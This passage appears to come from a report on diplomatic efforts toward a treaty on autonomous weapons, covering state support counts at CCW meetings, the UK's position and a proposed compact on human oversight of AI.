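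Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Løvold concluded that governments serious about legal rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could do so through the General Assembly or a separate conference like the one on landmines. Either would let supporters write a treaty without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join it.

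### Counting the supporters

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Eighteen months earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had told the consultations in New York that more than 120 states had publicly affirmed the need for a new treaty. Support had not necessarily fallen, because the larger number was a running total of every state that had publicly backed a treaty, whereas the 98 was tied to one conference of the CCW, which has 128 parties. A state can favour a treaty without belonging to the CCW, and a member may stay silent at a particular meeting. A figure of 130 also circulates and is probably a later version of the running total.

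The 66 CCW parties counted in August were ready to negotiate on the basis of a particular text. That was a stricter test of support than voting for the General Assembly's resolution, which 156 states backed, because a government can vote for a resolution expressing concern without wanting a treaty. The best measure of support for the proposal in November is probably the 98, though that figure does not show how many of those governments would have held out for a binding protocol.

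### The British position

The UK stayed outside the group of 42 in 2025, but that year it submitted joint working papers with countries both inside and outside the group. It submitted one with the United States and nine other countries, none of which had joined, and another with nine partners, including group members Denmark, Germany, Portugal and Sweden.

In September 2026 the UK also let through a final report it could have blocked. By Burkhalter's account, the report contained an agreed definition. The government had refused in 2024 to adopt a definition of its own, though accepting shared wording in a non-binding report is a smaller step than writing a definition into national policy. It is unclear which wording the UK supported at the Review Conference, or whether it was one of the 98.

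On 30 November, nine days after the conference ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims concern AI in general, but campaigners could argue that a weapon that picks its own targets would break the principle of human control. The government already maintains that "context-appropriate human involvement" keeps its weapons under meaningful human control, so it could sign such a compact without changing its policy on weapons.

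It is not clear how either Quaker body responded to Burnham's call or to the outcome in Geneva.
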